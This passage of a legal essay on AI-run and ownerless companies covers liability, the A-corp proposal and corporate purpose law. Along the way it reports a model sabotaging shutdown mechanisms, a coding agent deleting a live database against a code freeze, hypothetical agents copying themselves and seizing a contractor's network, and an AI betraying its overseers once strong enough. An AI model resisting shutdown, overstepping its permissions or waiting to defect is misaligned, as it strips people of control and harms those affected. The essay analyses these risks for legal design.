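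For the same reason, these bans would probably not stop the storage company, whose software claims no rights of its own. A court might use such a ban as evidence that the legislature wanted humans in charge, but the wording does not require any company to have a human owner or manager.

A ban on AI in corporate office would affect the storage company more directly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI from owning property and from serving as a director, officer or manager or in a similar role. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill that year. The storage company's founder could argue that her operating agreement appoints nobody and only requires the company to follow a program's decisions. A court might reject that argument if it looked at who actually runs the company. But she could normally avoid Ohio's rule by forming the company in another state, because of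 the internal affairs doctrine.

English law does not recognise AI as a legal person either, and Trowers & Hamlins knew of no proposal before Parliament to change that. As in the American states, AI's lack of legal personhood does not settle whether a company may let AI run it.

### The people each law keeps

The table compares the roles that bills and laws on company structure require a company to fill. A guarantor here is someone who must pay if the company cannot.

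| Law or bill | Owner | Manager or director | Representative | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poder Ejecutivo Nacional bill, automated company | At least one person, which can be a company | A human, or a company that appoints one | Usually a manager | None, though managers are liable for their own fault |
| Poder Ejecutivo Nacional bill, DAO | Identified token holders | Software can make decisions under the DAO's rules | At least one human | The promoter, for setting-up obligations only |
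| Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina bill, automated company | Shareholders, with the humans behind them identified | Software can run ordinary operations | A human compliance officer | Managers and shareholders who allow a long vacancy, plus insurance in some cases |
| Delaware corporation | Can be a company | Human directors, if it has a board | A registered agent, which can be a company | None |
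| Delaware LLC | Can be a company | Can be a company | A registered agent, which can be a company | None |
| Wyoming DAO | Can be a company | Members, alone or with smart contracts | A registered agent, which can be a company | None |

A human owner can replace the software and has a financial reason to notice when it performs badly. Laws that accept a company as the owner provide this oversight only if the chain of ownership ends in people. None of the laws in the table clearly requires a human to hold the right to profits. The lower-house bill comes closest, because it requires a company to identify whoever ultimately controls it or benefits from it, and an ownerless company might have nobody to name.

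A human director or manager can stop the software before it does harm, and may be liable for failing to supervise it. This protection depends on how well that person understands the software's decisions and how seriously they take the job. In Argentina's original text, managers are liable only when they are at fault, and a simplified company's charter can release them from some duties to the company. Owners normally appoint and dismiss managers, so if the storage company had a human manager but no human owner, nobody outside the company would have an obvious right to replace a manager who approved every decision without reading it.

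A representative does less. This person can sign documents and receive court papers, which would reduce the risk that the storage company loses a lawsuit because its software failed to respond to a summons. But a representative may have no power to change the software and no duty to pay for any harm it causes. A registered agent in Delaware or Wyoming does even less. It mainly passes on official documents, and it can itself be a company.

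Only a guarantor gives an injured person access to money beyond the company's own. Someone who may have to pay also has a strong reason to check the software. However, few people would accept unlimited liability for decisions they cannot predict, and a guarantor without much money adds little protection. The lower-house bill avoids part of this problem by making managers and shareholders guarantors only when they let the compliance post stay vacant. This threat would work on an ordinary company, which has managers and shareholders. But if the storage company's last owner had already left and its only human manager then resigned, there might be nobody the bill could hold liable for the vacancy.

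## Whether legal personhood would make such a company answerable for harm

Under both Argentina's bill and American LLC law, an AI-run company is liable with its own assets for harm that its software causes. Supporters expect this liability to compensate victims and also to make the software more careful, since the company would have to pay for any harm. This second effect matters most for an ownerless company, where no shareholder stands to lose anything if the software is careless.

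### The argument for deterrence

The argument has four premises: a victim can identify the company that caused the harm, the company has assets that a court can take, losing those assets would set back the software's goals, and the software recognises this and changes its behaviour. If all four are true, the threat of damages should deter the storage company much as it deters a human-run firm, even if the software cannot feel fear.

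Customers can easily identify the company because their contracts name it, but strangers have more difficulty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The example is hypothetical, but one commercial model can already direct up to 100 subagents. If the storage company's software had sent out these agents, the company might be liable without the victim ever learning its name.

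A name may also reveal little about who owns a company. In an experiment LoPucki describes, J.C. Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada company with an account at one of the five largest US banks by sending a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The experiments concerned human owners who wanted to hide, but a bank that is used to not knowing who owns a company is also unlikely to notice that a company has no owner.

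### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the storage company holds medical records and has a 10 per cent chance of leaking them, which would cause $50 million of harm to patients it has never dealt with. The expected harm is $5 million, so society benefits from any precaution that removes the risk for less than that.

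If the company has only $5 million, however, a court can take no more than that, so the company's expected payment is 10 per cent of $5 million, or $0.5 million. A security upgrade that costs $1 million and removes the risk would leave society $4 million better off and the company $0.5 million worse off. Software that weighs the company's costs correctly will not buy the upgrade, and making the software more rational will not change that. The company would need $10 million in assets for the upgrade to break even, and $50 million for its expected payment to match the expected harm.

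The same arithmetic applies to human-run companies, but people in those companies usually have something at stake too. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law can hold employees liable for their own wrongs, in addition to the employer, because employees know their own plans and can prevent the harm by not causing it. Directors can also go to prison. In the ownerless storage company, only the $5 million is at stake.

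A company without owners might have more assets to lose in a lawsuit. Shareholders can take profits out before a victim claims them, whereas an ownerless company pays no dividends and may build up a surplus. But its software could keep the company's assets low by renting everything it uses, or by moving the surplus to a second company. Creditors can sometimes reverse such transfers if they find out in time.

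### What the software has to lose

Arbel and colleagues support the third premise with what they call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all the computing power it runs on, whatever its goal. A court that takes a company's money therefore makes the software's goal harder to reach. AI safety researchers have long argued that agents with almost any goal will try to acquire resources. They usually treat this as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues see it as a source of leverage over AI.

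The thesis is convincing for long-term goals, because software that must preserve an archive for a century would fail if it went bankrupt in the third year. It is less convincing when the software can reach its goal before a court rules. LoPucki cites a program rewarded for producing widgets. Its best strategy might be to commission a factory and then destroy itself, and taking the company's money afterwards would not thwart its goal.

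Copying an AI also weakens the threat of punishment. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may give Betty her money and then willingly accept the punishment. Two storage companies run by copies of the same program could behave like the twins in the second case. A judgment against one company would do little damage to their common goal if the other could take over its customers.

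There is slight evidence that some models treat copies in this way. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the added words also drew attention to survival, which could explain the result even if the models had no concern for copies.

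The last premise is that the software will respond to legal threats. Arbel and colleagues observe that AI agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by trying another tool when one fails. They also built an online simulation where readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models react. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it behaves in ways that tend to bring that thing about.

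The software therefore seems likely to respond to legal threats in some way, but deterrence requires a reasonably accurate response. The software has to know the law, estimate its chance of getting caught, and consider a lawsuit several years away when making a decision today. In one incident that Arbel and colleagues cite, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze the code. The incident shows that an agent can disregard a clear constraint, but it does not test the effect of liability because the agent had no assets to lose.

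### Ways to raise the stakes

Lawmakers could require the storage company to hold $50 million before it accepts medical records. This would correct its incentives for as long as the money stayed in the company, but it would exclude careful small firms. If the requirement applied only when the company formed, it would achieve little, because the software could spend the money the next day. Founders may also avoid such rules by forming the company elsewhere. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that a company formed in Britain could do all its business in Denmark, even though this avoided Denmark's stricter capital requirements.

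Compulsory insurance does not depend on the company's own wealth. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would have to charge about $5 million plus its costs. If the insurer could verify that the company had bought the $1 million security upgrade, it could remove most of that charge, and the upgrade would save the company about $4 million. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would lose that incentive to buy the upgrade.

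Insurance would also give an outsider a financial reason to watch the software, which an ownerless company otherwise lacks. A country could require insurance from every company that trades there, wherever the company was formed. Premiums would be hard to set because insurers have little experience of harm by AI-run companies. Copies of one program may also share a flaw, so an insurer of a thousand storage companies could receive a thousand claims at once.

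LoPucki argues that under present law a founder can limit her liability by transferring the software to a company and giving up control. If she told the software only to maximise financial return and it later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended the crime and might have to settle for a lesser charge of launching it recklessly. Legislators could instead make a founder liable for all later damage if she leaves a company without an owner. That would discourage people from creating ownerless companies, but it would help few victims once the founder had died or spent her money. The change promised in Argentina could be read as requiring a permanent human guarantor, but the guarantor could still pay only what he or she owned.

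Dissolution can deter a company that has too little money to pay damages, because it also takes away future earnings. If the storage company's future business is worth $15 million, it has $20 million at stake. A 10 per cent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $2 million, which is enough to justify the $1 million upgrade.

Dissolving a company as a penalty works only if the business ends with it. LoPucki explains that software can form a second company in another jurisdiction, transfer the assets to it and dissolve the first, perhaps without outsiders noticing. The courts of one US state also cannot dissolve a company formed in another. They can seize property within their reach, but a company that rents its servers and keeps its money in bitcoin may have little property there.

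### LoPucki's case for keeping humans in control

LoPucki warns about crime and other antisocial business because he thinks that is where companies controlled only by software would have the greatest advantage over human-run rivals. Doing without people might save a file storage company some money, but in a criminal company it also leaves the police with nobody to arrest.

A program can already encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sue anyone. A company would give it a legal identity through which to spend the ransom. Bayern answers that a program can get the same access through one willing human, so companies without members add little to the danger.

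LoPucki replies that the human accomplice is also a restraint. Almost anyone would refuse to do certain things, and a person can be imprisoned or pressured by friends and relatives. Expanding the operation would mean finding more people and keeping them motivated, whereas software can copy itself almost instantly. The copies might cooperate without communicating, because each can predict the others by examining its own code.

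This is a good reason to think that ownerless companies would be useful to criminals, but it does not show that most of them would be criminal. Founders choose the initial goal, and LoPucki's list of possible motives includes philanthropy and curiosity as well as terrorism. How ruthless such a company would be also depends on its software. LoPucki wrote in 2018, before AI developers routinely trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained that way might refuse to do things that some human criminals would do. Still, a few founders who chose software without such limits could cause great harm, and the threat of having to pay damages would not worry them much.

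LoPucki opposes even experiments with such companies, but he thinks competition between jurisdictions makes a ban nearly impossible. The internal affairs doctrine and similar rules abroad let founders choose whichever company law suits them. Governments earn money from registrations, and company fees and taxes supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. If a government banned control by software, founders would register elsewhere and it would lose that income.

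He thinks an effective system would have to regulate AI programs directly, ban them from controlling companies, make every company reveal the people behind it, and trace money across borders in real time. He adds that rich AI-run companies could oppose these reforms, since the US Supreme Court allows corporations to spend money on elections.

The history of ownership disclosure partly supports LoPucki. In 2018 he cited a forecast that gave an earlier version of a US disclosure bill a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress did enact a disclosure law in 2021, but Arbel and colleagues note that the Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States. European Union countries had begun to require disclosure by the time LoPucki wrote. Wyoming ended LLC management by software alone in 2022, although founders could still form companies elsewhere. Competition between jurisdictions seems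 to weaken regulation without making it impossible.

Governments can also act through laws other than company law. In reply to LoPucki, Arbel and colleagues propose requirements at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and computing power. A storage company registered on a distant island would still need customers and servers. Such requirements are more promising than a ban that a founder can avoid by registering elsewhere, but they would fail if enough server providers did not check who was renting from them.

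### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues think AI-run companies could prevent harm if the law required them to have human owners and made every action traceable. Under their A-corp proposal, a change of ownership would take effect only when the public register recorded it. The storage company's founder could not simply leave, which Bayern's method allows her to do.

Each act on the company's behalf would need a cryptographic credential, a digital proof of authority that others can check but cannot easily forge. The owner would give a master key to a managing AI, which could issue more limited credentials to other AIs. For example, one credential might only allow an AI to inspect servers, while another might let it spend up to $100. A public registry would let a supplier's computer confirm an AI's authority in milliseconds. After an accident, investigators could trace the credentials back to the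 company and its owners. The law would treat every act with a valid credential as the company's own, so the company could not argue that an AI had exceeded its orders.

The A-corp proposal is technically plausible because similar technology already protects bank transfers and websites. But strangers cannot check credentials before an accident, and some buyers prefer suppliers who leave no record. Arbel and colleagues therefore believe the law will eventually have to make AI agents use A-corps for actions that affect the public, and make businesses verify them. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they criticise Argentina's bill for holding companies liable without giving victims a way to find out whose agent harmed them.

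The A-corp does much less to solve the judgment-proof problem. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use the new form. In the medical records example, the owners would normally lose no more than the company's $5 million. Courts can sometimes make owners pay personally, for instance when the owners have given the company too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want judges to do so aggressively. They would even accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. Without such a change, the patients would know whom to sue but could still be $45 million short.

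A bolder part of the theory is that A-corps would lead AIs to form lasting units with coherent goals. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, one AI wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the master key and gives the second full control, the second may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and the first will have no legal remedy. The first therefore has an incentive to share full control only with AIs that have the same goal. It can give others narrow permissions and expand them as trust grows. Some may work for the company in return for the use of a little of its money.

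Selection is supposed to weed out companies whose AIs work at cross-purposes. For example, if two AIs with rival goals both gain full control of a company, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does. The companies that survive should respond to liability, because the AIs best able to prevent harm would also lose the most if a court ruled against the company.

This account assumes that the managing AI's goals last. The AI has a reason to protect next year's money only if it expects next year's manager to use that money for the same ends. Arbel and colleagues recognise that an agent may receive updated weights, a new prompt and new memories until it is unclear whether the original still exists. The company remains the same legal person after an update, so it still owes its debts. But that does not give the old manager a reason to protect assets that a new manager will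 spend differently. The account also requires the AI to recognise goals like its own, and Arbel and colleagues concede that it may not reliably know even its own goals.

Selection removes incoherent companies but not those whose goals drift, so it does not solve this problem. It also does not necessarily favour safe companies. Of two otherwise identical storage companies, the one that skips the $1 million upgrade has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the leak and keeping the money, which it can then use to undercut its more careful rival.

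Another difficulty is that a human owner can take the A-corp's profits as dividends, leaving the AI with less reason to protect them. Arbel and colleagues accept this, and suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend some of the company's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. In an ownerless company, the AI could use the whole surplus. The incentive argument therefore applies at least as well to ownerless companies, which the A-corp's ownership rule would forbid. Requiring an owner does, however, add a person who can replace the AI and whom a court may be able to reach.

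Arbel and colleagues also address the fear of sudden betrayal, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue harmful goals openly. They argue that A-corps would keep the AI's wealth where courts can see and seize it, that an AI with a lawful way to prosper has less to gain from rebellion, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop it. They do not claim to have solved the problem. These restraints could work while the AI is weaker than the courts and its rivals, but an AI planning betrayal would wait until it was no longer weaker. The other companies also might not help if they ran on the same model and shared its goals.

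Another objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that AI will become more important in any case, and that without A-corps the gains may go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could exclude AI from critical sectors. This assumes that people will still have enough political power to do this once AI-run companies are rich, which is part of what the objection disputes.

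### Suing the firm behind the software, or building software that obeys

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law should treat an algorithm like an employee when a corporation controls it and benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, even if no human employee did anything wrong. This requires no new kind of legal person, and an established firm often has more money to pay damages than a company created to hold one program.

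The approach suits an AI-run subsidiary better than the ownerless storage company, which has no parent to sue. The nearest substitute for a parent is the firm that supplies the company's AI model, which collects fees and may be able to cut off access. But the supplier does not choose the company's goals or share its profits, so a court might find it has too little control or benefit to be liable. If courts did hold suppliers liable, suppliers would probably refuse to serve ownerless companies or require insurance, which could prevent more harm than the lawsuits themselves. An ownerless company could avoid this pressure by running a freely downloadable model.

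In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose instead that developers build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. The law would impose duties directly on these agents. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current language models can read and interpret the laws themselves.

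A law-following agent would refuse to commit fraud even if its company had no assets to lose. The A-corp is meant to deter lawbreaking even when the software would not obey the law for its own sake, provided the penalties are large enough. The two ideas are compatible, and Arbel and colleagues suggest that training AIs as part of an A-corp could make them more responsive to legal incentives.

Law-following AI works only if somebody builds it and nobody tampers with it. Arbel and colleagues cite a model released by OpenAI from which users had removed most of the safeguards, and a founder who wanted a ruthless company could start with something similar. Even a company that obeys the law may be unable to compensate the victims of its accidents. A storage company could try to follow every law and still leak the medical records by mistake, and its $5 million would cover only a tenth of the harm.

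## What the law says a company is for

Liability limits how a company may act, while company law also deals with its aims, usually under the heading of "purpose". That word covers three different things. The objects clause in a company's founding documents states what business the company may do. Other rules determine the beneficiary, meaning the people for whom managers must run the company. Many companies also announce a mission, which may have no legal force.

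The Ford Motor Company's early history includes all three. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court quoted the company's 1903 articles, which gave its purpose as making and selling cars, motors and related devices. This objects clause did not settle who should get the profits. Henry Ford wanted to put most of them back into the business, and two shareholders sued him over it. Ford had also announced a mission, telling the press that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of his industrial system.

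### What business a company may do

Courts in Britain and the United States once treated any act outside a company's objects clause as *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers", and therefore void. In 1875 the House of Lords applied this doctrine to the Ashbury company, which made railway carriages and had agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. The judges held the contract void and ruled that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make it valid.

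The doctrine assured investors that their money would stay in the business they had chosen, but it meant that a builder could finish the work and then discover that he had no contract. Lawyers began to write objects clauses that listed every business they could think of, and legislators later removed most of the doctrine's effect. A Delaware corporation can now give its purpose as any lawful activity. If it adopts a narrower clause, a contract that falls outside the clause is still normally valid. Shareholders, the corporation itself and the state's attorney general can object only in certain kinds of lawsuit. The uniform LLC act also allows any lawful purpose, whether or not the company seeks a profit.

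Argentina's rules on objects clauses have changed direction several times. The Inspección General de Justicia, the national companies inspectorate, loosened them in 2016. In *Resolución General 5/2020* (2020), it condemned that change as a serious misreading of the companies law and restored the stricter wording of 2015. A later resolution in the Boletín Oficial (2025), Argentina's official gazette, criticised the inspectorate for giving itself the power to demand a single object.

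The latest change, General Resolution 11/2026, lets a company combine activities without showing that they are connected, and lets a simplified joint-stock company again choose "any lawful activity" as its object, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Florencia Galante of the corporate services firm TMF Group told the newspaper that the resolution achieves part of what the government's companies bill would do, without waiting for Congress. A software-run company with "any lawful activity" as its object could move from file storage to lending or property without having to amend its charter.

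A founder could write a narrow clause to prevent this. Suppose the storage company's operating agreement allows it only to store and return customers' files, and the founder then leaves. The clause is now harder to change than in an ordinary company, because no members remain who could vote to widen it. If the software then lends $200,000 of the surplus to another AI-run company, one could argue that the loan is not the company's act, since the agreement gives effect to the software's decisions only within the founder's conditions. But somebody would have to make that argument in court. The borrower already has the money, and customers have little reason to care as long as their files are safe. A state attorney general might be able to intervene, but would first have to learn about the loan.

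The old doctrine did not have this weakness, because the other party to a contract could also argue that the contract was void. Companies that traded with the storage company would have had a reason to read its objects clause first. Legislators could revive the doctrine only for ownerless companies. This would again be unfair to outsiders who failed to check, but checking would be easy if the clause were in a public register that software could read, like the one Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps.

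Even an enforceable clause would restrict only the kind of business, not its size. The Dodge brothers sued Ford, complaining that he planned to buy iron mines, ships and steel plants, all to make cars. The trial court blocked his proposed new plant, but as Kawaguchi recounts, the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. By similar reasoning, the storage company could buy data centres and power stations and still be in the business of storing files.

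### For whom directors must run it

American lawyers have argued about whom a company should be run for since at least the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review* (Zingales, *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*). Berle defended shareholder primacy, the view that directors must run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Dodd thought companies also had duties to workers, customers and the public.

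The best-known defence of shareholder primacy is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and must do what they want, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He thought an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, and by more than is good for the company, is spending someone else's money. He compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it without being elected. He did not object to a sole proprietor giving away his own profits, and he accepted that the founders of a hospital or school might want its manager to provide services instead of making a profit. On his view, managers must follow the owners' wishes, and should pursue profit only because most owners want it.

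Courts reached similar conclusions in disputes over specific sums. Ford Motor made almost $60 million in profit in the year to July 1916 and had more than $50 million in cash. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, announced an end to special dividends and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 per cent, complained that the price cut alone would cost the company $40 million in a year. The court ordered Ford Motor to pay a dividend and said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of stockholders", a statement lawyers still cite.

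The Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986) dealt with a conflict between shareholders and lenders. Revlon's directors were resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, and had earlier issued notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of the company's shares. When the notes' market price fell from around 100 to 87.50, the holders threatened to sue. The directors then accepted an offer from another bidder, Forstmann Little, which promised to support the notes but demanded terms that effectively ended the bidding.

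The court blocked those terms. It held that directors may consider other groups only if there is "some rationally related benefit accruing to the stockholders". Once the sale of the company was inevitable, the directors had to get the highest price for the shareholders. The noteholders were entitled only to the rights already in their contract.

A Delaware court applied the principle to craigslist in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company, whose website carried most of its classified advertisements free of charge, and eBay owned 28.4 per cent of it. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill" that would have greatly diluted the holding of any new investor who acquired 15 per cent or more. They said they feared that eBay would buy shares from their heirs and abandon the company's public-service mission. The judge admired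 the mission but cancelled the pill, holding that a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders.

The judge wrote that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, "there would be no one to object", a remark that matters especially for companies without owners. In his account, the duty to pursue profit protected eBay's investment and was not owed to the public.

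### The discretion directors have in practice

Courts rarely apply the strict rule that these cases suggest. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If a shareholder cannot rebut that presumption, the decision stands as long as it has "any rational business purpose". Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains that courts look at how independent directors reached a decision and do not second-guess the decision itself.

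Suppose the storage company still has shareholders and a human board, and the board cuts prices by 20 per cent. A shareholder sues, saying that the cut will cost $500,000 a year. If the directors studied the market and concluded that lower prices would attract loyal customers, they will almost certainly win, even if they turn out to be wrong. They might lose if their minutes recorded that they expected no benefit to shareholders and cut prices only to help customers.

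The craigslist founders could have defended their free advertisements in the same way. The judge pointed out that free listings attracted the users that New York estate agents and some employers paid to reach. But the founders made no serious attempt to show that their approach increased profits. He applied the business judgment rule to a change in board elections that removed eBay's power to choose a director, and let the change stand. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge also cancelled an issue of new shares that had reduced eBay's holding to 24.9 per cent.

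Directors can decide which state's law will govern them. Morris James (2026) describes a case in which shareholders challenged a company's plan to move its legal home from Delaware to Nevada, saying that directors would face less risk of liability there. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed an earlier ruling for the shareholders because, on the facts alleged, it found no material special benefit to the directors or the controlling shareholder.

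### The case for a wider group of beneficiaries

The American law professor Lynn Stout argued that the law does not require directors to maximise shareholders' profits. She regarded the famous sentence in *Dodge v. Ford* as an aside in a dispute between a controlling shareholder and a minority, which the court could have settled without any general theory of the company. The *Revlon* duty arises only in certain sales of a company. At other times, the business judgment rule lets directors raise wages or protect a neighbourhood if they can give a plausible business reason. Stout also doubted that shareholders have a single interest to maximise, since some plan to hold their shares for decades and others will sell within days.

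With the economist Margaret Blair, she offered a positive reason for this freedom. Workers learn skills that are useful only to one company, and suppliers build equipment for a single customer. No contract can fully protect such investments. In their theory, people may be more willing to make them if the board can balance the claims of every group that contributes, shareholders included, and no group can take the gains for itself.

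Miller (2023) rejects the stakeholder reading of Delaware law and finds it "shocking" that eminent professors defended it for decades. He cites *Revlon* and an earlier Delaware decision as proof that directors may help other groups only when shareholders also benefit. Miller is more accurate than Stout about the rule that Delaware judges state, which *eBay v. Newmark* explicitly confirmed. But Stout's account is closer to what judges can enforce, because a director who favours workers can usually describe the decision as an investment in morale.

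Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 puts some of this compromise into statute. Directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, but they only have to consider employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. If a company's purposes go beyond its members' benefit, its directors must promote those purposes instead, so British law already recognises that a company can be for something other than its members.

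### Public benefit corporations

A founder can also give directors a wider duty by forming a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. According to Weil, nearly two dozen such companies are publicly traded or plan to be, and AI is among the industries that use the form.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit can be almost any positive effect on "persons, entities, communities or interests" other than the shareholders. "Entities" appears to include companies, so a public benefit corporation might exist to serve AI-run businesses, but its directors would still have to consider the people it affects.

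The statute gives no weights for this balance. Suppose the storage company takes this form and promises to preserve scientific data. Raising prices would bring in another $1 million a year but lead some small laboratories to delete their files. The directors could lawfully raise prices or leave them unchanged. They satisfy their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless their decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

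The laboratories could not sue to enforce the balance, because directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The minimum stake would be $200,000 in an unlisted company worth $10 million, and $2 million, or 0.04 per cent, in a listed company worth $5 billion. An earlier version of this rule, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), let holders of that size sue on the company's behalf. The present wording bars smaller holders from bringing any action to enforce the balance.

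The company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter requires publication. Shareholders receive the information and hold the right to sue, but they may want the company to neglect its mission if that increases profits.

The first written ruling on how these duties apply to a change of control involved such shareholders. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was short of cash in 2025, and a committee of independent directors accepted money from two existing lenders. The deal let the lenders raise their combined holding from about 25 per cent to almost 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had a *Revlon* duty to seek the best price.

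In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that this duty conflicts with the statutory balance and does not apply to public benefit corporations, and it dismissed the shareholders' claims. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the shareholders had accepted that the committee was independent and had criticised only its treatment of their financial interests. Nobody in the case argued that the directors had neglected the public benefit, and the people that benefit was meant to help had no right to bring that claim.

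### When there are no shareholders

Suppose the ownerless storage company has paid its bills and has $1 million left. It could cut prices, buy more servers, give the money to a public archive or keep it. The rules on beneficiaries offer little guidance, because most are written for companies with shareholders. The American cases above also concern corporations, and this company is an LLC, so a court could apply them only by analogy.

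The public benefit form would not solve the problem. If a corporation has no shareholders, one of the three interests that directors must balance is missing, the report has no recipient, and nobody can own the 2 per cent of shares needed to sue. Delaware has a similar form for limited partnerships, but the Delaware Code gives the right to sue to people with at least 2 per cent of the partnership or its profits. Two companies that own each other would technically have shareholders with the right to sue, but the software running both would have to decide to sue itself.

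Creditors could replace shareholders as the beneficiaries of a company near insolvency, but their interests are a poor guide to what a rich company should do. When a company cannot pay its debts, its creditors gain or lose from its decisions. If the storage company owes $10,000 and has only $6,000, an extra $1,000 goes to them. But if the company is solvent, its creditors have no claim on the $1 million surplus. They will receive what their contracts promise whether the software spends the surplus well or badly, and *Revlon* treated such contracts as sufficient protection. They would probably prefer the company to keep the money as a safety margin, even if it never did anything useful with it.

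The founder's stated mission is a better guide for a solvent company, because an LLC need not seek profit. Friedman's view of hospitals and schools also supports this, since he thought their managers were responsible mainly to the people who established these institutions. If the founder wrote that the company exists to preserve scientific data at the lowest sustainable price, the software should spend the surplus on lower prices or more reliable storage.

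*eBay v. Newmark* casts some doubt on this answer, because the judge criticised the founders for trying to bind later shareholders "from beyond the grave". His reasoning depended on shareholders who wanted a return, so it would not necessarily defeat the mission of a company with no such shareholders. The bigger problem is that missions are usually short and circumstances change. If the mission is to store files reliably, it is unclear whether the company should spend $1 million on a fourth backup or on new customers. Ordinary owners can settle such questions as they arise, but this founder has given up her right to.

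The law might instead require managers to serve the company itself. Greco and Guarnera quote Delaware's current rule for ordinary corporations, which requires directors to seek to maximise the company's long-term value "for the benefit of the stockholders as residual claimants". If a court ignored the absence of stockholders and applied the rest of the rule, the software would have a duty to make the company as valuable as possible, without any particular beneficiary. It would probably spend the $1 million on more servers, then spend the profit from those servers on still more. In an ordinary company, shareholders can demand some of the money, as the Dodge brothers did.

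That reading keeps the rule but drops the reason for it. Courts tell directors to maximise value for the sake of the residual claimants, and an ownerless company has none. Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money would not apply either, but his political objection would be stronger. He disliked executives acting as unelected officials even when shareholders had chosen them, and perhaps no living person chose the software that controls an ownerless company's surplus.

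Blair and Stout's theory gives a more attractive meaning to the interests of "the company itself". These could be the interests of everyone who contributes to the company, so the software would share the gains among customers, suppliers and workers. For the storage company, that might mean lower prices and better terms for the technician. But the theory relies on a board that can judge competing claims fairly, and people would gain much less if every customer and supplier were another AI-run company.

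The remaining answer is that the company does not have to serve anybody. The remark in *eBay v. Newmark* that there would be "no one to object" suggests this, as does the freedom to form a company for any lawful activity. The storage company would still have to pay its debts and obey the law, but it could use its surplus for any lawful purpose its operating agreement allowed.

For a solvent LLC with a clear mission, the founder's instructions have the best legal claim, because they are terms of the agreement under which the software acts. If the agreement only requires the company to follow its software, the law probably requires nothing more specific. The practical result may be the same in both cases, since there is no member to sue. But the difference could matter if the software is built to obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because it might then respect a duty it found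 in the agreement even if nobody could enforce it.

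## Whether a stated purpose changes what a company does

A stated purpose can influence managers even when no court will enforce it, because it sets out what they are supposed to achieve. Economists disagree about whether managers can follow a purpose with several parts. Other researchers have checked whether companies that announce a wider purpose then behave differently.

### One measure or several

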